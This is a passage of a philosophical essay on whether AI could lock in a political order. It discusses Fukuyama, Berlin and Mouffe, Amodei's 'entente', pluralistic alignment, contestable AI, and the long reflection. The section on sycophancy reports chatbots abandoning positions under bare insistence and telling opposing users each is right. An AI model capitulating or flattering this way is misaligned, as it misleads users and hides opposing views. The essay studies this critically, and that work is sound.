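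The third part of the study used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 real conversations that 167,062 users had with versions of ChatGPT over about a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts in the users' messages, picked out the 2.5 per cent most closely related to morality, politics or religion, and measured how varied these were. They tested whether the variety shrank over time, and whether it turned downward when a new version of the model replaced an old one.

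The diversity of value-laden concepts fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three version changes with enough data. Among the most active 1 per cent of users, diversity was lower after the updates on all six measures, but only two of those differences were statistically significant. The researchers say they don't know why the drops occurred and call for randomised trials.

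Their measure also tracks the topics people wrote about rather than their beliefs. A user who stopped asking about religion and started asking for help with tax law would appear less diverse even if their convictions had not changed.

Other studies support parts of the loop. In experiments with 1,401 people, published in late 2024, Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot found that AI systems trained on slightly biased human judgements amplified the bias, and that people who then worked with these systems became more biased. One task was judging whether a set of faces looked more happy or sad, which is far from politics. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues gave open-ended requests to more than 70 language models and found that models from different companies often produced very similar answers. Many called time a river when asked for a metaphor about it. Competition between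 AI companies may therefore protect diversity less than the number of products suggests.

But chatbots can evidently loosen convictions as well as harden them. In a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, people who believed a conspiracy theory believed it about a fifth less after talking with GPT-4, and the effect lasted at least two months. In this case, though, the chatbot moved people toward the mainstream view.

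This is very far from permanent lock-in. The WildChat records cover one year, the changes might reverse, and users could still read newspapers or close the website. Lock-in in Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's sense would mean that everyone with power held one of a few remaining sets of values and was very unlikely ever to adopt another. The studies bear more on how a society might drift into agreement than on whether it could later move away from it.

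### Amodei's "eternal 1991"

The clearest link between the debates about AI and Fukuyama is Dario Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei remarks that Fukuyama had written of a final triumph of liberal democracy and that "that hasn't happened yet", then describes how AI might bring it about. He hopes for an "eternal 1991", which he explains as "a world where democracies have the upper hand and Fukuyama's dreams are realized".

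He doesn't think AI favours democracy by nature. It may cure diseases whoever controls it, but it will also help autocrats with propaganda and surveillance, so democracies have to win an advantage. He proposes an "entente", a coalition that would secure the supply of advanced chips, develop AI quickly and keep the necessary equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority, and would share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. Eventually even its worst adversaries would do better to support it in return for those benefits than to keep competing. He calls the triumph of liberal democracy "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely".

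Much of this fits poorly with Fukuyama's 1992 argument, which expected the desire for recognition to lead people to liberal democracy. A government that gives in because it faces what Amodei calls "a superior foe" has yielded to strength without being persuaded that democracy is better. The second half of Amodei's plan is closer to Fukuyama. He expects people who are healthier, better educated and free from censorship to want democracy for themselves, and he imagines AI advisers that help dissidents to organise. He also hopes AI could treat citizens more fairly in court and make constitutions "more self-enforcing", an idea that resembles MacAskill's constitutional AGI but is milder.

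Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence*, published in January 2025, praises Amodei's ambition but finds the geopolitical plan "woefully under-specified". Better models would not produce military superiority until somebody had built new weapons, and the Pentagon buys weapons slowly. Rivals have often copied advances in AI quickly. An announced plan for lasting American supremacy might also provoke China into the war the plan was supposed to make unnecessary. The physicist Max Tegmark argues against the entente strategy on the grounds that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, so a race to build one would have no winner. If he is right, the coalition might end up with a permanent order that is not democratic.

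By 2026 Amodei was writing more about the dangers. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he warns of totalitarian states from which people "can't escape". He considers the Chinese Communist Party the most likely to build one, but he also worries about AI companies, including by implication his own, and about democratic governments. Democratic safeguards assume that repression needs the cooperation of many people. He still wants democracies to be stronger than autocracies, but he would forbid democracies to use AI for mass surveillance or mass propaganda at home.

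He also makes a new claim, that AI might make democracy "the only viable form of government if humanity is to have a good future", much as the industrial revolution made feudalism unworkable. The analogy fails because feudal states couldn't compete with industrial ones, whereas Amodei fears AI-enabled autocracy because it would work so well. His argument is really that autocracy would become intolerable, since its subjects could never get rid of it. That argument supports fighting for democracy but gives no reason to expect it to win.

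### From "cannot be final" to "should not be made final"

Amodei connects AI with Fukuyama, and Arena Magazine repeats the connection. None of these writers on AI discusses Derrida, Anderson, Berlin or Mouffe, whose arguments were about governments run by people. Applying their four objections to lock-in is therefore an inference.

Fukuyama's theory gives a reason to distrust a permanent order. He bases human rights on human nature, so he can't count a regime as a success if its rulers redesign people to suit it. A ruler who had designed his admirers would get even less satisfaction from their praise than Hegel's master gets from his slave's. Even if everyone were content under such a regime, it would not be the end of history as Fukuyama understands it.

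Anderson's test becomes unreliable under lock-in, because a sufficiently powerful government could make every alternative infeasible by arresting anybody who tried one. It would then pass the test however badly it ruled. A fair test would have to consider what could work if people were free to try it. Anderson's patience would no longer help either, because a socialist gains nothing by waiting a century if nothing changes in that time.

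Derrida thought that critics could always appeal to justice against an existing order. Under lock-in they would still be right to do so, but it might change nothing. The state that jailed him in Prague depended on guards, clerks and Soviet support, and it fell when enough people stopped cooperating. Its fall is weak evidence about a state that could run without their cooperation. His moral claim that the living owe something to people not yet born still stands, and anyone who deliberately locked in an order would violate that obligation.

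Mouffe's objection has two parts. She predicts that conflict will return as extremism if politicians suppress it, though good enough surveillance might prove her wrong. She also holds that a democracy whose citizens can't contest its basic terms is no longer a democracy, and no technology affects that claim. A machine that enforced the German constitution's protected principles, but ignored the article that lets the people replace the constitution, would preserve liberal rights by ending popular sovereignty. But Amodei's wording suggests that an "eternal 1991" means only that democracies stay stronger than autocracies, in which case their citizens could still change their own institutions.

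Advanced AI affects Berlin's argument the most. He held that a society that fully realises all genuine values is inconceivable. This does not rule out a final order dedicated to that ideal, because rulers can enforce an ideal they cannot achieve. The Soviet Union punished people for seventy years in the name of a harmonious society that it promised but never produced. An AI instructed to realise every value would have to sacrifice some of them whenever they conflicted, and so would in effect impose a ranking, perhaps one that nobody had chosen or even noticed.

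So the objection has to change from "it cannot be final" to "it should not be made final", a moral claim that needs moral premises. Pluralism supplies some of them. If regimes A and B are both unbeaten, people living under A may one day have good reason to prefer B, and locking in A would take that choice away from them and from everyone born later. If new needs appear, a permanent order would fail people in ways its founders couldn't have foreseen. Both reasons apply to a liberal order as well as to a tyranny, even if the founders were wise and most people agreed with them.

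These objections leave room for making some things permanent. Berlin believed that every decent society rules out slavery and mass murder, so a permanent ban on only those would deprive people of little that he thought worth having. MacAskill raises a harder problem. If people who could lock in a tolerable order decline to do so, they may leave fascists free to lock in a worse one. Pluralism doesn't establish how likely that is, or how much risk of a worse order people should accept to keep a better one possible.

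## Whether AI can keep disagreement open

People who think nobody should make a political order permanent want today's AI systems not to quietly settle contested questions for their users, and they want nobody to use more powerful systems to settle those questions for good. Better design may help with today's systems, but preventing a permanent settlement may require a kind of power that pluralists distrust.

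### One score for every answer

Companies train chatbots partly by asking people which of two answers they prefer. They use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score, and then adjust the chatbot until its answers score highly. Spizzirri (2026) objects in *The Specification Trap* that a single score ranks things that nobody can rank if Berlin is right.

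In the standard method, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, *a* and *b*:

chance of preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)).

Suppose the question is whether voting should be compulsory, as it is in Australia. Answer A recommends it for the sake of equality, because poorer people tend to vote less when they don't have to. Answer B opposes it for the sake of liberty. If the raters split evenly, both answers get the same score, whether the raters don't care, half of them are firmly on each side, or every one of them is torn.

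If somebody then improves the wording of A and raises its score by 0.1, the formula implies that 52.5 per cent of people will prefer A to B. Better prose might well sway raters who didn't care, but it shouldn't settle the matter for someone torn between liberty and equality. Chang used such small improvements to show that two options can be unequal without either being better. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) traces the fault to the data, since raters usually have to pick one answer and can't say that the two are incomparable.

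Engineers can instead keep a separate score for each value and discard only the options that another option beats. Spizzirri considers this a real improvement but says it postpones the problem, because several unbeaten options remain and the system still has to act on one. It can apply hidden weights, which brings back the single scale. It can choose arbitrarily, but then he thinks nobody can claim its choice reflects human values. Or it can ask a person every time, which is impractical for a system that makes millions of decisions. He thinks written principles have the same defect, because telling a chatbot to be both helpful and harmless only states the conflict between the two.

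The obvious reply is that everyone who acts has to choose. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) uses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student who had to decide between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. Whichever he chose, his decision wouldn't show that he had measured his mother and his country on one scale. He could have acted on a preference, broken a tie at random, or made a commitment without any common measure. A long series of choices reveals more. A statistician might calculate from a thousand prison sentences how many months a particular judge takes off for remorse. But the figure would describe the judge's habits without showing that the judge used it or that it was right.

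Spizzirri's objection is therefore too broad if it applies to any system that chooses, since it would then apply to the judge as well. He also relies on the most radical reading of Berlin, but Berlin thought people could weigh conflicting values in a particular case.

Wang argues that systems built to find the best option can't identify hard choices. Scoring options on a single scale always produces a winner or a tie. Listing every unbeaten option has the opposite fault, because it treats too many choices as hard. If the two values are human life and dessert, then preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake are both unbeaten, yet nobody would find that choice hard. A system that can't identify hard choices can't reliably refer them to a person. Wang explores an ensemble of models as a remedy. For example, the system could flag a choice for a person when models with different priorities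 disagree. That might work for a policy on organ transplants but not for a self-driving car, which has to pick a path at every moment.

A chatbot also differs from a judge in scale. Judges vary in their habits, and a higher court can overrule them. When one chatbot advises hundreds of millions of people, even a slight tilt toward liberty or equality works like a policy that nobody adopted. Pluralists have more reason to object to one system making the same choice for everybody than to AI systems making choices at all.

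### Many views in one answer

If a user writes that compulsory voting is "just authoritarianism dressed up" and asks a chatbot to agree, three proposals for keeping disagreement open lead to quite different responses.

Pluralistic alignment means designing AI systems to serve people with conflicting values instead of one averaged set. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three versions:

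- An *Overton* model gives the whole range of reasonable answers, so the user would read the arguments from liberty and equality side by side. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable.
- A *steerable* model answers from whatever perspective the user requests, such as a libertarian's or a social democrat's.
- A *distributional* model matches a population. If 70 per cent of citizens favoured compulsory voting, about seven in ten of its answers would favour it too.

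These versions of pluralism can conflict. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) compares the answers that Llama 2, an older model from Meta, gave to yes-or-no questions before and after alignment training. Before the training, the model mostly gave one side. Afterward, it gave both sides in a single answer far more often, but its answers varied less when the same question was repeated. That tradeoff is probably good for a user who asks only once, since a distributional model would give her one opinion picked by chance.

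An answer that sounds even-handed can leave out the views of everyone who holds a definite opinion. According to *Coordinates of Capability* (2026), Poole-Dayan and colleagues found a moderate negative correlation between how many legitimate viewpoints a model covered and how politically neutral it was.

Somebody also has to decide which opinions are reasonable. For example, a list of views on compulsory voting could include or omit the view that experts should govern and nobody should vote. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends checking a model's list against views that people actually support, and admits that the result depends on who proposed the views and who judged them defensible. Mouffe raised the same problem with Rawls, whose consensus of reasonable citizens left out anyone he had defined as unreasonable. If the list is published, people whose views it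 omits can at least object.

The single score is hard to avoid even here. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a benchmark of 60 questions in which a judge model estimates, from 1 to 5, how well an answer represents each user. The benchmark averages these ratings within groups of like-minded users, then reduces them to one score for the whole model. The score is harmless as a rough measure of coverage, but if developers trained a model to maximise it, they would again be deciding how much weight to give each group's sense of being represented.

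### Disagreement that survives pressure

*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) argues that listing different views isn't enough to keep disagreement open. Chatbots tend to agree with whoever is talking to them, partly because the raters who train them like agreement. A chatbot may tell both a supporter and an opponent of compulsory voting that they are right. Both views then appear in its output, but neither user sees the opposing one.

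They ask a chatbot to mark its view as one among several ("scoping"), name the opposing view ("signalling"), and change its position only for a reason ("repair"). Such a chatbot would tell the user who objects to compulsory voting that many people see the matter as one of equality. If he then wrote "Don't both-sides this. Just agree", it would keep the equality argument in its answer, because he had added no evidence or argument.

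The researchers tested this with 198 two-message conversations in which the second message only insisted. They gave all of them to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 to GPT-4o. Both models have since had several successors.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Second answer moved toward the user's view | 73.2% | 81.4% |
| Changes of position that raters judged principled | 18.4% | 11.2% |
| Changes of position that raters judged to be capitulation | 49.1% | 62.3% |
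| Average overall score, from 0 to 1 | 0.21 | 0.14 |

The overall score multiplies the marks for scoping, signalling and repair, so an answer that fails on any one of them gets zero. A chatbot that stood firm and named the equality argument, but didn't present its own view as partial, would score the same as one that gave in. Averaging the three marks instead raises Claude's result from 0.21 to 0.34.

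The figures for principled change are weaker evidence than they appear. The users offered no new reasons, so a model was unlikely to have a good reason to change its position. The raters also had to record doubtful cases as capitulation, which makes the capitulation figure closer to a maximum than to the minimum Vishwarupe and colleagues call it. And in a third of the conversations the user's claim was broadly correct, so moving toward it may have been right. The most useful finding is that insistence alone moved the answers most of the time. Claude did best on questions with checkable facts and worst on personal ones, where a person might most need to hear another view.

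The researchers acknowledge that their test's rules for a principled change favour cited evidence. If a farmer changes the chatbot's answer by describing the long walk to her polling station, a strict rater might call the change capitulation because she offered experience instead. The researchers don't discuss the political risk that a chatbot that argued back in the same way with every user could move public opinion more than one that flattered them all. It would be safer for the chatbot to keep the opposing case visible than to defend a position of its own.

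### AI that people can contest

Shaw, Ye and colleagues (2025) drew on Mouffe in *Unsettling the Hegemony of Intention* to build an image generator that confronts users with disputed interpretations of what they asked for. They were responding to an incident in early 2024, when Google's Gemini model depicted Nazi soldiers as people of colour. Google had tried to make its images diverse without involving the people who requested them.

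The tool searches Wikipedia for pages related to the request and ranks them by how controversial they are, measured by edits per editor. It then offers interpretations, with reasons, that challenge what an average person would picture. Someone who asked for "a good citizen" might have to consider a protester who refuses to vote before getting any images.

In the test, 29 people made collages with the agonistic tool and three others. When adding an image, they described it as an expansion of their original intention 21 per cent of the time with the agonistic tool, compared with 8 per cent with a tool that suggested more attractive wordings, 7 per cent with one that added diversity automatically, and 3 per cent with a plain generator. The study suggests that people will reconsider when they get a reason and keep control. But the participants worked alone in a laboratory with nothing at stake,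 whereas Mouffe's adversaries are organised groups who want power.

Contestable AI for public services comes closer to her meaning. If an electoral commission used AI to decide which non-voters to fine, a woman who was in hospital on election day would need a way to appeal. Residents might also want a say in which excuses the system accepts, and opponents of compulsory voting would want to change the law it enforces. *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023) sets out five loops for contesting public AI systems, from individual appeals through system development to policy, and notes that most research concerns individual appeals or participation at an early stage. The research therefore serves the hospital patient much better than people who object to the fines altogether.

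*Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) adds that information about a system helps only if people can understand it and act on it. The commission could publish its code and the woman in hospital might still not know how to challenge her fine. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) concludes more generally that alignment is a matter of ongoing governance. LaCroix would ask whether the commission's system is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost", and let the people it affects dispute the answer.

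*Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) warns that inviting people with conflicting views into a design process may turn into tokenism. It can also become an excuse for never deciding. *The urban right to AI* (2026), a dissertation on public space in Montréal, proposes settling some matters by negotiated standards while documenting the contested ones and leaving them open to appeal. An electoral commission could agree on how to measure turnout and still leave open whether higher turnout justifies the fines for not voting.

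Of the three proposals, only contestable AI gives citizens any power over the outcome. It is also the only one that depends on institutions outside the software, so an appeal button would change very little in a country without independent courts.

### Leibo's case against convergence

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) argues, citing Mouffe, that societies hold together despite conflicts that nobody can argue away, because they have courts, legislatures and customs for managing them. The group, led by Joel Leibo, a researcher at Google DeepMind, rejects a hope behind much work on alignment, that people share a deep objective and disagree only because they misunderstand it.

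In a second paper, *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) oppose what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the idea that rational people with enough time and information would end up with a single ethics. Their main example is coherent extrapolated volition, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that a powerful AI should do what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had matured further in one another's company. Leibo and colleagues reply that education, information and time to think haven't removed deep disagreements so far, and that anyone who treats those disagreements as errors will be tempted to override the people who disagree.

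Yudkowsky wanted the AI to act only where people would agree if they knew more and thought more clearly, and to hold back where they would disagree. But his plan still replaces what people say they want with a calculation of what they would want, and they couldn't easily check that calculation.

The evidence against convergence is also weaker than Leibo and colleagues imply. Nobody has observed people under ideal conditions, so persistent disagreement under ordinary ones doesn't show what would happen. Some old disputes have ended, including the one over whether slavery is permissible. Leibo and colleagues also go further than Berlin by refusing to assume convergence even on what we ordinarily call facts. This is awkward for researchers who offer empirical evidence for their own view, though they soften the position by admitting that better information can resolve some disagreements. Their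 practical advice requires only the modest claim that designers shouldn't count on convergence.

The advice is to build many specialised systems instead of one for everybody. Different communities would shape the norms of the AI they use, the systems would keep adapting, and users, developers, platforms and regulators would share authority over them. A comedy writer and a technical help desk could then have different chatbots without either having to accept the other's.

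Religious communities are a harder case, because a strict congregation might want a chatbot that won't tell its teenagers how to leave. This resembles the Ottoman arrangement, which kept peace between communities but didn't protect members from their own community. Leibo and colleagues say communities must respect "broader societal constraints", and a right of exit could be one of them. But somebody has to write those constraints and enforce them on everyone, so a common framework is still necessary.

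### A long reflection

William MacAskill similarly advises against steering the very long-term future toward a specific utopia, because most past visions of the ideal society look terrible now, and ours may have faults we can't see. An educated Roman who had fixed the world's values, for example, would have kept slavery. MacAskill proposes aiming instead for what he calls viatopia, a state from which people could still reach a very good future, whatever that turns out to be. In viatopia, the risk of catastrophe is low, many moral views can flourish, and people make major decisions carefully.

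This suits pluralists better than any utopia, although it assumes that some futures are much better than others and that people could recognise them. It is related to an older idea, the long reflection. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord proposed that humanity should first make itself safe from extinction and similar disasters, then take as long as it needs to work out what future it wants, and only then commit to one. The reflection might last centuries. Some choices, such as who may settle other star systems and under what rules, could be very hard to reverse once people had spread too far apart to meet or be governed together.

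Ord says that the ultimate aim would be a "final answer" to what the best kind of future is. If ethics has no truth to discover, he would settle for whatever people would agree on after ideal reflection. Berlin's argument applies directly, since he denied that the true answers to such questions must be compatible. Fukuyama thought people had already found the final principles of government. Ord places the discovery in the future and doesn't say what it will be, but he too expects a final answer.

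If reflection left some disputes unresolved, Ord would look for the best conciliation between the remaining views. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse doubt that most people would converge on the right view and act on it, and they put more hope in bargains. If one group cares most about wilderness and another about building great cities, each can give up land that matters more to the other. Bargains work badly when a group's values concern what everyone does. A group that thinks AI systems are persons can't accept a deal in which others own them, any more than an abolitionist could accept slavery in the next county. The outcome of a bargain also depends on how much power each side had at the start.

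Whether the long reflection repeats the mistake of a final order depends on how it ends. People can reflect together without assuming that they will agree. Agreement might even be good evidence if societies with little contact reached it separately, but it would be poor evidence if everyone had consulted the same few chatbots. If people stop reflecting and make an irreversible choice, however, they decide for everyone born later, whose needs Berlin thought nobody could foresee. A pluralist could accept a long reflection more easily if the choices that followed remained as reversible as possible. Some choices can't be reversed, and endless delay can also close off options, so pluralists have reason to be cautious about irreversible choices but not to rule them out.

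Robin Hanson made the more practical objection to a long reflection in 2021. He argued that most irreversible change comes from many small decisions, such as people moving to cities or adopting a new technology. To prevent such change for centuries, somebody would have to control far more than weapons and spacecraft. He concluded that a long reflection would need a world government much stronger than one that only guarded against disasters, and that living under it would change what people valued.

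### An authority against lock-in

Hanson's objection raises a dilemma even without a long reflection. If advanced AI makes lock-in possible, a single group that achieves it can end everyone else's freedom to change course. Preventing this would require an authority that could detect and stop every attempt for as long as the danger lasts, but that authority would have most of what it needed to impose a lock-in of its own. Leibo and colleagues want to keep any one patch of their social quilt from becoming dominant, but they don't explain who could stop a patch that was about to.

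The length of the guardian's mandate matters because the risk of capture accumulates. Suppose, for illustration, that in any decade there is a 1 per cent chance that someone captures the guardian and uses it to lock in their own values. The risk is about 5 per cent over fifty years and about 63 per cent over a thousand. A temporary guardian may be worth that risk if the danger it guards against is also temporary, for instance because defences against a takeover improve. If the danger is permanent, a guardian that never lapses is likely to end up being used for the kind of takeover it was meant to prevent.

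The usual answer is to divide the power. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear plants without governing anybody, and states could inspect one another's largest computing centres in a similar way. Such a weak authority would be hard to abuse, but states could easily defy it, as North Korea did when it withdrew from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The world could live with one more nuclear state, but a single successful lock-in might be irreversible.

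### Rules that people can amend

The founders of any such authority would have to decide whether later generations could change its rules. Either choice can go wrong, as two historical cases show.

In March 1861, trying to prevent a civil war, the United States Congress approved a constitutional amendment that would have barred any later amendment giving Congress power over slavery in the states. A few states ratified it, but the war ended the effort. Had it been ratified and held, it would have made the country's worst institution the hardest one to remove. Germany's constitution, by contrast, was easy to amend, and this helped to end democracy there. In March 1933 the German parliament, with its Communist members under arrest or in hiding, used the amendment procedure to let Hitler's government make laws without parliament.

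In 1789 Thomas Jefferson suggested a compromise in which every constitution would expire after 19 years. He thought the living had no right to bind the unborn, and he calculated the figure from tables of mortality. James Madison replied that a government which kept expiring would be weak, and that some debts benefit the people who inherit them. Expiry also works only if someone can enforce it. Hitler's enabling law was supposed to lapse after four years, but by then his parliament had no opposition, and it renewed the law.

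| Kind of rule | What it protects against | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Amendable by an ordinary majority | The founders' mistakes | A temporary majority abolishes later choices |
| Amendable slowly, by large majorities | Sudden seizures of power | A minority blocks a change that most people need |
| Expires unless renewed | A guardian that outlives its purpose | The rulers renew it themselves, or it lapses while the danger remains |
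| Unamendable | Any later majority | The founders' mistakes become permanent |

Fukuyama could accept a permanent rule of equal rights, since he bases those rights on human nature. But he also thinks recognition satisfies people only when others give it freely, so he would have reason to want citizens to be able to reject the rule and choose not to. Berlin's common core would support a permanent ban on slavery and mass murder, with most other rules left open to amendment. Gray would want something more like a treaty between different regimes, and would distrust a world authority that enforced liberal rights. Anderson's test also requires that the ownership of the machines that do most of the work be open to change, a condition that writers on lock-in rarely mention. If voters could change their government but not that ownership, socialists could never find out whether their alternative was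 feasible.

Derrida and Mouffe would object most to any unamendable rule. Derrida wanted stronger international law, but thought that people must always be able to criticise law in the name of justice. Mouffe prefers a world with several centres of power to one with a single authority. Both could perhaps accept a narrower rule that only forbids abolishing people's power to amend the other rules. Such a rule would make very little permanent, and it would rule out dictators because an open future has to stay open to people who arrive later.

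Even that rule needs an interpreter, because somebody has to judge when a change to the rules would prevent later changes. The German law of 1933 was formally an amendment, and its supporters could say they were using the people's power to change the constitution, not abolishing it. A court whose members retire can make mistakes, and a determined government can pack it. An AI with fixed values would be harder to corrupt, but its understanding of what counts as an open future would then be the one thing nobody could revise. Pluralists have more reason to choose the court, though they would have to accept some risk that it fails.
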